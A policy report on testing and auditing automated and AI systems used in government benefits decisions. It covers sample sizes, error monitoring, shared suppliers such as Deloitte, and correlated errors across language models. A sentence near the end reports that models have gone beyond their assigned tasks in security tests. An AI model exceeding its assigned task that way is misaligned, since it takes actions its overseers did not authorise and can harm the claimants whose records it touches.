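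Once the system is in use, the developer must collect and analyse performance data for the rest of the system's life and report serious incidents. The authority must watch how the system operates, tell the developer about problems and keep the logs for at least six months. That may be too short for an auditor. In the British child benefit case, state auditors began fieldwork about six months after the first suspensions. The Act also sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require an agency to check a random sample of decisions.

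Developers can decide that a system on the high-risk list does not pose a high risk, for example because it only prepares a case for an official. They must still register it, but the 2026 amendment reduced the information they have to provide, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Regulators can ask to see the reasoning behind the decision. A tool like Avola probably falls outside the Act because it runs on fixed rules.

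### The US rules for high-impact AI

American federal rules are already in force. In its memo M-25-21 of April 2025, OMB told agencies to apply seven minimum practices to high-impact AI by 3 April 2026 or stop using it. They must:

- test the system before using it
- assess its likely effects, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help to develop it
- monitor it for harm
- train the staff who use it
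- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback.

Small, temporary pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual practices by explaining why in writing.

AI counts as high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI used to decide on benefits, detect fraud or control access through biometrics is high-impact. Agencies can rebut the presumption, and did so for 110 uses in the 2025 inventory. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that many of those agencies argued that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision, a test she considers extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked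 on the previous administration's rules, would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

Friedler's test would protect claimants better. A fraud score determines who has to send in bank statements and perhaps wait for money, but an agency could say that the score only suggests whom to investigate and that the investigator's findings are the principal basis for any decision. Similarly, the federal personnel office advised agencies in August 2026 that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), although OMB's list includes pre-employment screening.

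FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that in April the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required fields for 90 high-impact uses and stopped using four others. It also reports that the Department of Energy changed two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them, and that the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had not published updated inventories. The deadline clearly made some agencies act, but the public can't tell from a completed form whether a system is accurate.

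### Checking a random sample of decisions

To measure a system's error rate, an agency can sample its decisions at random and have experienced staff work out the right answer for each. The sample has to include claims the system didn't flag. Reviewers should not see the system's result until they have reached their own. They also need new evidence, such as payslips or a call to an employer, because rerunning the same database check would repeat its errors.

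The number of cases depends on the precision the agency wants. With *p* for the expected error rate and *m* for the margin of error, the formula is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

The figure 1.96 means that about 95 in 100 such samples will give an estimate within the margin. For an error rate of 5% and a margin of two percentage points, the agency needs

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02² = 456.2

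or 457 cases. A government with 500 systems would need 228,500 reviews a year. At one hour each, and 1,600 working hours per person, that takes about 143 full-time staff. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has around 6,000 staff working on Targeted Case Reviews alone, so a large government could afford this. But the estimate is sensitive to the time per case. If a proper review takes a full day of eight hours, the government needs over 1,100 people.

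Halving the margin of error to one percentage point would quadruple the number of reviews. Small systems need only modestly fewer reviews than large ones, and a system that makes 1,000 decisions a year still needs 314.

A simple random sample may also contain too few flagged claims to estimate precision well. The hypothetical fraud check described earlier flagged 65,000 of a million claims, so a sample of 457 would include only about 30 flagged claims. The agency could instead sample 200 flagged and 257 unflagged claims, then scale each group's results up to the group's full size.

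| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 65,000 | 935,000 |
| Claims reviewed | 200 | 257 |
| Claims that each review represents | 325 | 3,638 |
| Mistakes found | 151 honest people flagged | 1 wrong claim missed |
| Estimated mistakes in total | 49,075 | 3,638 |

The estimated error rate is 52,713 in a million, or 5.3%. If the agency divided the 152 mistakes by the 457 reviews without scaling up, it would report 33%. The estimate of missed claims is still poor because it depends on a single case. The agency would have to review about 4,100 unflagged claims to estimate the share of missed claims among them to within 0.2 percentage points.

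Breaking the results down by group also takes a lot of staff time. To measure the error rate to within two points for each of five groups, an agency needs 457 reviews per group, or 2,285 per system. For 500 systems that would take about 714 staff. An agency can reduce this work somewhat by combining several years of samples, but then it will be slow to notice a change. The groups should include regions as well as traits such as age and sex, because HMRC's travel match was much less accurate in Northern Ireland than elsewhere.

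### The food benefit samples as a working model

The United States has sampled food benefit decisions in this way for decades. Each month, every state draws a random sample of households that receive SNAP. State reviewers check each household's file, interview the household and verify its circumstances. Federal reviewers then recheck some of these cases and adjust the state's result if its reviewers were too lenient with their own agency. In fiscal 2024 the national error rate was 10.93% of benefits, the sum of overpayments (9.26%) and underpayments (1.67%).

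States also sample cases in which they refused, suspended or ended benefits. A review of current payments would miss these cases. Reviewers check whether the decision was right and whether the agency followed the proper procedure, including sending a clear notice. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect, which probably comes from these reviews.

Because the samples measure the whole process, they can find errors made by fixed rules, trained models, officials or claimants, but a state that wants to know how often its software was at fault also has to record which systems handled each case. Neither sample includes eligible people who never applied.

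SNAP's history also shows that reviews can become biased when money depends on the result. States could face penalties for high error rates and, for a time, earn bonuses for low ones. The federal government published no national error rate for fiscal 2015 and 2016 because it had found that many states' reviews were biased, and several states later paid to settle claims that they had manipulated theirs. A 2025 law makes even more money depend on the error rate. From fiscal 2028, states with rates of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of benefits.

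A state under this pressure could reduce its payment errors by demanding more paperwork. That would probably make some eligible people give up, and the payment error rate doesn't include them. A government that copies the model should therefore give wrongful refusals as much weight as wrong payments, and the agency that benefits from a good score should not do the final check.

### Alarms and false alarms

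An annual sample might reveal a fault only after it has affected people for a year. To find it sooner, the agency can review about 38 cases a month and plot the share of errors on a control chart. The chart has a line at the usual error rate and a limit that chance alone will rarely take the results past. Engineers often set the limit at three standard deviations. For a 5% error rate it is

5% + 3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 38) = 15.6%

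Six errors in 38 cases (15.8%) would set off the alarm. If nothing has changed, this happens in about 1% of months, so 500 systems would produce about 60 false alarms a year (500 × 12 × 0.01).

With such a small sample, the agency would detect a severe failure quickly but could take months to notice a gradual decline. If the error rate jumped to 30%, the agency would almost certainly get an alarm in the first month. If it doubled to 10%, the chance of an alarm would be about 17% a month, so the agency would take about six months on average to notice.

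Alarms have the same base rate problem as fraud flags. If the error rate has doubled in 10 of the 500 systems, the agency would get an average of 1.7 true alarms and 4.9 false ones a month, so only about a quarter would be true. Reviewing more cases after each alarm would therefore be better than switching off the system. Checking another 150 cases after each of the year's 60 or so false alarms would take about 9,000 hours, or the work of about six people.

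Agencies can also monitor figures that don't need sampling, such as how many claims they approve, suspend or close because someone didn't reply. In Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, Amanda Renteria, who heads the nonprofit Code for America, recommends watching for sharp drops in eligibility. Suppose an agency renews 92% of 10,000 claims each month, and this rate normally varies by about one percentage point. An alarm set at a three-point drop would catch a coding error that wrongly rejected 500 people, but would probably miss one that rejected 200.

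A drop in enrolment is hard to interpret if the law has just changed. When Medicaid's work requirements start in 2027, enrolment will probably fall because some people no longer qualify and others qualify but fail to prove it. An agency can begin to separate the two groups by counting how many people it found ineligible and how many it removed over missing paperwork, then checking a sample of each. It also needs a forecast to compare the numbers with. Arkansas had not estimated how much care its formula would take away, according to Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who sued the state. He told Axios that for more than a year and a half, nobody on the state's staff could explain how the formula worked.

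These alarms compare a system with its own past, so they can't catch a mistake that has been there since launch. Robodebt's income averaging was wrong from the first day, and a random sample that included fresh payslips would have exposed it.

### Starting small and agreeing when to stop

An agency can limit the damage from a new system by trying it first on a few people or in one small area. Renteria recommends trying systems in small counties before using them across a state. A small county may not be typical, so it is better to choose several places at random and compare them with places that keep the old method, as Jharkhand did with fingerprint checks.

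The agency should decide in advance which results would make it stop. Otherwise, officials who have promised savings can find a reason to continue. In HMRC's travel match, for example, 39% of the families who faced an enquiry in the pilot turned out to be eligible, compared with 61% in the national rollout. HMRC could have opened 100 enquiries under the new procedure, waited for them to finish and agreed to pause if 50 or more of the families were eligible. If the new procedure had been as accurate as the pilot, the chance of pausing it by mistake would have been about 2%. At the rollout's true rate, HMRC would have had a 99% chance of pausing after enquiries into 100 families instead of 23,794.

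Waiting for all 100 is necessary because enquiries into eligible families tended to finish first, so the early results would have looked worse than the final ones. The wait might have cost HMRC two or three months of savings. The rule should also cover effects on claimants, such as the average time to restore a payment, which HMRC could not calculate.

### Which systems to check first

Few governments will pay for 457 reviews of every system, so they have to choose. The number of people affected is a starting point, but the severity of the harm and whether the agency can repair it also matter. A wrong letter, for example, does much less harm than a wrongly stopped benefit. Canada's rules on automated decisions already consider reversibility. The lowest of their four impact levels is for brief, reversible effects, and the highest is for permanent ones.

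A simple score multiplies the number of people by the loss from one mistake and by the share of that loss the agency can never remedy. The error rate is not yet known, so the table assumes 1% for every system. All the other figures are invented too.

| System | People a year | Loss from one mistake | Share never made good | Lasting loss if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for home-care hours | 4,000 | £10,000 | 90% | £360,000 |
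| Fraud score that suspends payments | 30,000 | £1,000 | 50% | £150,000 |
| Data match that prompts a phone call | 300,000 | £20 | 50% | £30,000 |
| Appointment reminders | 2,000,000 | £1 | 100% | £20,000 |

The care formula comes first, although it affects the fewest people, because nobody can later provide the care a disabled person has missed. Money is a crude measure of such harm, so the government could put some systems in the top group regardless of their score, including any that can remove someone's only income or accuse them of fraud.

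The score depends on what happens to people after a system produces a result, not on whether the system uses machine learning or whether an official formally makes the decision. If an agency starts suspending payments because of a data match that used to prompt a phone call, the matching system should move up the list even if its code stays the same.

The government could then divide the work like this:

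| Group | Systems | Reviews for each system | Hours a year | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 50 | 2,285, for results on five groups of people | 114,250 | 71 |
| Middle | 150 | 100 | 15,000 | 9 |
| Lowest scores | 300 | 100 for each of 30 chosen at random | 3,000 | 2 |

The total is about 83 staff, compared with 143 if the government treated every system alike. The government still gets results by group for the 50 systems that could do the most lasting harm, but results for the other systems are less precise. With 100 reviews each, the margin of error around a 5% error rate is more than four percentage points, so the government can notice a very bad system but can't compare two ordinary ones.

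The lowest group gets random checks because its scores may be wrong. The scores depend largely on what agencies report about their own systems, and an agency can underestimate the harm in good faith. HMRC, for example, expected its travel checks to be a small burden on eligible families. If the checks find a serious problem in one or two of the 30 sampled systems, there are probably 10 or 20 like it among the 300, and the government should score the whole group again.

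## Shared suppliers, shared data and general-purpose models in benefits offices

A government that checks 30 of its 300 lowest-priority systems can estimate how many of the rest have serious problems. It can't tell from those checks whether many systems might go wrong in the same month, because that depends on what they share. Systems with the same supplier, data source or underlying model can all go wrong at once, which engineers call common-cause failure.

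### How a shared component changes the odds

Suppose 50 agencies each run a system that has a 2% chance of a serious fault in any year. The expected number of faults is 50 × 0.02, or one a year, whether the systems have nothing in common or all depend on one component. But if they share a component, a fault in it could make all 50 fail in the same year.

| | Separate systems | One shared component |
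|---|---|---|
| Expected faults a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with no faults | 36% | 98% |
| Chance that ten or more agencies fail in a year | about 1 in 20 million | 1 in 50 |
| Chance that all 50 fail in a year | practically zero | 1 in 50 |

Most real systems fall between the two columns. If a shared component accounts for only a tenth of each agency's risk, all 50 fail together about once in 500 years. A year with ten or more failures is then about 40,000 times as likely as it would be with separate systems.

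Sharing also undermines the earlier estimate that the errors of 500 systems would stay close to 500,000 a year. That estimate assumed that error rates vary independently, which gave the total a standard deviation of about 22,400. If the error rates of every two systems have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation is

1,000 × √(500 × (1 + 499*ρ*))

With a correlation of just 0.1, it rises to about 160,000, and the 500 systems protect against a bad year no better than ten independent ones would.

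### The contractor behind many Medicaid systems

The consulting firm Deloitte dominates the building and running of the computer systems that decide who gets Medicaid. KFF Health News, a nonprofit newsroom, counted Deloitte contracts worth at least $6 billion with 25 states. The company cited its experience with similar systems in 31 other states when it bid for more work in Michigan, according to NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*.

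Marie Noon, a disabled woman in Michigan, applied for a Medicaid programme that covers disabled people who work. Medicaid should count only half the earnings of some disabled applicants. Her lawyer believes the system used the wrong income formula because it failed to recognise her as disabled, although the state already had that information. The state refused her in September and approved her the following January, and until then she paid for her medicines herself.

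Similar faults have appeared in other states that use Deloitte. Michigan and Texas moved disabled people from full coverage into limited programmes for services such as family planning. In Tennessee, claimants said in a class action that the state's system did not reliably test whether people qualified through several disability categories. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that the state had broken federal law and violated the Constitution. Fortune (2024) reported that new mothers in Florida abruptly lost coverage because of a computer fault.

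Deloitte told NPR that it had found "no system anomalies causing routine denials of Medicaid for people with disabilities", and pointed out that the states own the systems and set their specifications. The reporting describes coded eligibility rules, not machine learning, and doesn't establish that the states share faulty code. Medicaid's disability rules are complicated enough that different contractors could make the same mistakes, and nobody has compared Deloitte's error rate with its competitors'. The cases are therefore good evidence of repeated faults but weaker evidence that the faults have a common cause.

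The evidence that states depend on the company is stronger. In 2010 Michigan's auditor found that the state could not maintain its system on its own because the contractor had not passed on the necessary knowledge. By then the original contract, worth about $70 million, had grown by $50 million. Michigan says it can now run the system itself. KFF Health News found that states often pay far more than the original contract price for changes, which can delay fixing errors. *Senators Press Deloitte, Other Contractors on Errors in Medicaid Eligibility Systems* (Pradhan and Liss, 2025) reports that a group of senators opened an inquiry into Deloitte and other eligibility contractors in October 2025.

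### The same renewal fault in 30 states

Separately run systems can also fail in the same way at the same time. During the pandemic, a rule stopped states from ending Medicaid coverage. When it expired in spring 2023, every state began reviewing its whole caseload. Federal rules require states to renew people automatically when existing data, such as wage records, show that they still qualify. States must check each person separately, because a child can qualify when a parent does not. But PBS reported that some systems asked the entire household for more information and dropped everyone if nobody replied.

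On 30 August the federal agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), ordered all states to check for this fault. By 21 September, 30 states had reported it, and nearly 500,000 people were due to get their coverage back, according to CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023).

CMS did not name a common supplier. Florida and Texas, both Deloitte customers, told CMS that their systems were checking people individually, according to Georgetown CCF (2023). If they were right, using the same contractor can't fully explain the fault. More likely, many states had misapplied the same federal rule, and the mistake did little damage until they all resumed cancellations together. Hiring a different contractor in each state would not have prevented that. But because the fault was the same everywhere, CMS could describe it in one letter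 and get 30 states to act within about three weeks.

### One wrong record in several programmes

When agencies share data, one error in a person's record can affect several programmes. Suppose a woman receives a pension, food aid and health coverage from three agencies. If each agency keeps its own records and independently lists one living person in 1,000 as dead, the chance that she loses all three benefits is one in a billion. If all three use one central register with the same error rate, the chance is one in 1,000.

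The expected number of wrongly stopped benefits is the same in both cases, but the shared register concentrates the losses on fewer people. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, three households that each lose £300 from a monthly income of £1,000 suffer a total harm of 1.07. One household that loses £900 from the same income suffers a harm of 2.30, more than twice as much for the same total loss.

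Haryana's linked database wrongly marked some living people as dead, which could make a person lose both their pension and their ration card. The state publishes separate totals for the two benefits, so the figures don't show how many people lost both.

A shared error is also harder to challenge. Three agencies that list someone as dead seem to confirm each other, even if they all copied the same record. South African applicants faced this problem when their appeal tribunal repeated the database check that had led to the refusal. If an agency corrects only its own copy, the next update from the central register may bring the error back.

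Keeping separate records also causes problems, because the records will disagree. Axios reports that small discrepancies, such as slightly different incomes on two aid applications, can cause eligible people to lose their benefits. Shared data also let states renew Medicaid without sending out forms, which CMS considers one of the best ways to keep eligible people covered. So it is usually better to share the data and have the central register send every correction to all the agencies that use it.

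### Whether language models make the same mistakes

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that shared algorithmic advice can benefit each organisation that uses it and still leave society worse off, according to *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026). Each organisation may choose the most accurate tool available, but if they all choose the same one, a person it misjudges can't get a different answer elsewhere. In 2022 Bommasani and colleagues studied whether models built from the same components tend to produce the same results, and whether this leads to "systemic exclusion", in which every employer rejects the same applicant.

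*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. The study used 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. For 349 models answering harder questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

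Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently. Two of Kim's co-authors argued in 2024 that monoculture can still help job applicants on average, because a similar number of people get hired and those with several offers have more choice. That argument doesn't apply to benefits, since wrongly refusing one eligible person doesn't give the money to another.

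Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how much of this agreement is excessive. Two models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. When they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared. But they also found that this adjustment can hide real monoculture, because questions that expose a blind spot shared by every model in the group look hard. Among OpenAI's models alone they found almost no excess agreement, and it appeared only as they added other companies' models to the comparison. They could not tell whether the questions were hard or the models shared a blind spot.

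An agency needs to know why two models misread the same case. If the cause is that the case is hard, a second model from another company will fail on it too, and the agency would do better to send such cases to experienced staff.

The latest measurements suggest that changing supplier achieves little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both accept is

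*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The researchers tested 15 models, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

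The formula helps to explain why. If two models each accept 10% of false claims, both will accept the same 4.2% of false claims at the higher correlation of 0.36, and 3.3% at the lower one. Halving each model's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 would reduce the share that both accept to 2.0%. An agency choosing a second model to check the first should therefore give accuracy priority over how different the two models are.

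Adding more models doesn't prevent shared errors either. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, although that is only 17 problems. In a test closer to benefits work, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

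None of these tests used benefit claims. Models that read pay stubs and letters may share different errors from the ones seen in these tests, and an agency can find those errors only by testing the models on its own cases.

### General-purpose models in American benefits offices

American states have a strong reason to try these models. The error rate for SNAP food benefits was 10.62% in fiscal 2025, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. Under the 2025 law, most states whose error rates are still 6% or more will pay 5% to 15% of benefit costs from October 2027. Medicaid's work requirements will add more checks. Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026) argues for using AI for these checks, provided that states do so carefully.

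Blake and Axios describe projects at very different stages, and WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026) covers one that was still a plan in August 2026.

| State | Use | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, Nevada, West Virginia | AI flags possible problems in food benefit cases | The states have invested in the technology |
| Several states | Chatbots answer questions about Medicaid eligibility | States are introducing them |
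| New Hampshire | Google's Gemini helps to collect information for unemployment claims | Officials are working on it with Google |
| Florida | AI reviews food benefit eligibility | The legislature put it in the 2027 budget |

Some tools in the table may not use a general-purpose model, and none of the three articles gives an error rate for any of the tools. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports that earlier tests of older chatbots on SNAP and Medicaid rules had mixed results, and that the chatbots often risked giving wrong information confidently.

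*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of what such tools could do. It simulates checks that experienced staff make before a state pays a new or renewed food benefit. In one version, staff look for mistakes in cases selected by a risk score. In another, a language model also compares the documents in each file and flags specific discrepancies for staff. In the simulation, using the risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining it with the language model's flags.

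Chohlas-Wood took the errors from real food benefit records but assumed that the AI would catch 80% of the errors visible in the documents and that 80% of its flags would be right. Another assumption was that staff would need 5 minutes to check a flag, compared with 10 minutes to search one part of a case without the AI. The AI's advantage persisted under many other assumptions, but Chohlas-Wood describes the effectiveness of generative AI on this task as "largely unproven". A model also can't find income from a job that the claimant never mentioned.

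The simulation also assumes that the model catches or misses each error independently of the others. A real model might consistently misread one kind of document, such as handwritten pay records from small employers. It could still catch 80% of errors overall, but in every state that used it, its mistakes would repeatedly affect the same families.

In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which arranges contracts for the US government, announced that federal agencies could use OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools for $1 each. Edwards (2025) objects in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* that this could make the government reliant on two companies and that a breach at either could expose sensitive data. The offers are for federal agencies, whereas states run Medicaid, SNAP and unemployment insurance, and having access to a model doesn't mean using it in benefits decisions.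 But a very low price makes it easier for many offices to end up with the same model without anyone deciding that they should.

A shared model is especially risky when an agency uses it both to make decisions and to check them. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 10% of eligible claimants, and the agency uses a second model with the same error rate to assess their appeals. If the errors were independent, 1% of eligible claimants would be refused twice. With the correlation of 0.36 that Gorbett and colleagues measured within model families, 4.2% would. If the same model handled both stages and read the same file, nearly all of the 10% could be refused twice. An appeal therefore needs new evidence or a person who can examine the case afresh.

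### What suppliers disclose

An agency can't judge how much risk it shares with others unless it knows what it has bought. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, asks suppliers to fill in a form with 23 open questions. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people from suppliers and government.

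Of the 39 forms, 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. None of the reported tests used a public data set. Twenty-two forms received the lowest score for training data. Suppliers were better at describing what their product was for, and several saw the form as a chance to market it. The products included chatbots and tools for processing permits, so the findings may not apply to large eligibility contracts, for which a state can demand more.

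Some suppliers could not have answered fully even if they had wanted to, because they had built their products on another company's general-purpose model and could not see its training data or internal workings. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the forms to start a conversation, then relying on independent audits and trials. Several of their interviewees suggested letting suppliers identify the underlying model from a standard list. An agency could not judge accuracy from the answers, but a government that collected them could count how many of its systems depend on each model.

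Britain has a similar problem on a larger scale. In *Rewiring the state* (June 2026), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that the public sector depends on a few large technology providers, such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business AWS, and that the government seems "worryingly comfortable with this". The finding covers digital services in general, not only benefits. Public bodies spend more than £26 billion a year on digital technology, but a think-tank director told the committee that this spending is not very comprehensively mapped, because mapping it in detail takes so long that officials don't do it every year. Without an up-to-date map, ministers would struggle to say which services would stop if one provider failed.

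### Testing once and failing everywhere

The best argument for a shared component is that many agencies can test it together. Suppose a fault affects one case in 1,000. An agency that reviews 457 of its own cases has a 37% chance of seeing it. If 50 such agencies use the same component and pool their reviews, they can expect to see the fault about 23 times in 22,850 cases. They can then pay for one correction. This works only if the agencies share their results and run nearly the same version. States whose systems come from one contractor but follow different specifications may get little of this benefit.

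Suppose 50 agencies share a component, and joint testing cuts its yearly chance of a serious fault to 0.5%, compared with 2% for each agency's separate system. The expected number of failing agencies falls from 1 to 0.25 a year, so the shared component is four times safer if harm is proportional to the number of failures. But simultaneous failures might do disproportionate harm because call centres, legal aid offices and reviewers can't cope with them all. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, the shared component is about six times worse, with an expected harm of 12.5 (0.005 × 50²) compared with about 2 for separate systems that fail independently.

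The evidence from Medicaid doesn't settle which assumption is closer to the truth. Small, scattered failures are easier to cope with but also easier to ignore. Nearly half a million people lost coverage because of the 2023 renewal fault before CMS stepped in, but its scale drew a national response. Noon's lawyer hears from two or three people a month who have been refused under the same Michigan programme, and she has not been able to get a meeting with officials about the cause.

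Some advocates of diversity in AI systems want governments to buy from several suppliers. The blog post *AI in Government* (prue, 2025) cites a US Defense Department policy from the 1960s to the 1980s that required at least two factories to be able to make critical electronic parts. A second supplier protects well against an outage or a sudden price rise, but much less well against wrong answers, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

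Agencies can keep most of the advantages of sharing by introducing changes in stages. If two of the 50 agencies run a new version for a month while the rest keep the old one, a fault that appears during that month will affect two agencies instead of 50. The agencies should also be able to return to the old version and keep paying existing claimants while they switch back.

### Many narrow systems built on one model

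Counting a government's systems can therefore give a misleading idea of how its risk is spread. If 200 offices use the same general-purpose model to read documents, a fault in that model could affect all 200 narrow systems. A register that lists each system but not its underlying model would not show this shared risk.

The two kinds of oversight also leave a gap. A developer may test a frontier model for dangerous abilities without checking whether it can read a Michigan pay stub, and a state auditor may check how well the system reads pay stubs without being able to examine the model itself. Someone has to test the model on actual benefits work, and usually only the agency has the cases to do so.

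An agency can reduce the risk by giving the model very little to do. For example, the model could copy the wage from a pay stub into a form, the claimant could confirm the figure, and the agency could calculate the benefit using a published rule. The model can still make a mistake, but its output is one number that anyone can check against the pay stub. A model with permission to change records or contact claimants is much harder to test. It also introduces some of the risks of frontier models, since models have gone beyond their assigned tasks in security tests.

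Even a model with one small task can change when its supplier releases a new version. The agency should keep a set of old cases with known answers and test every update on them before accepting it. Otherwise, its decisions could change even though nobody at the agency has changed any code.
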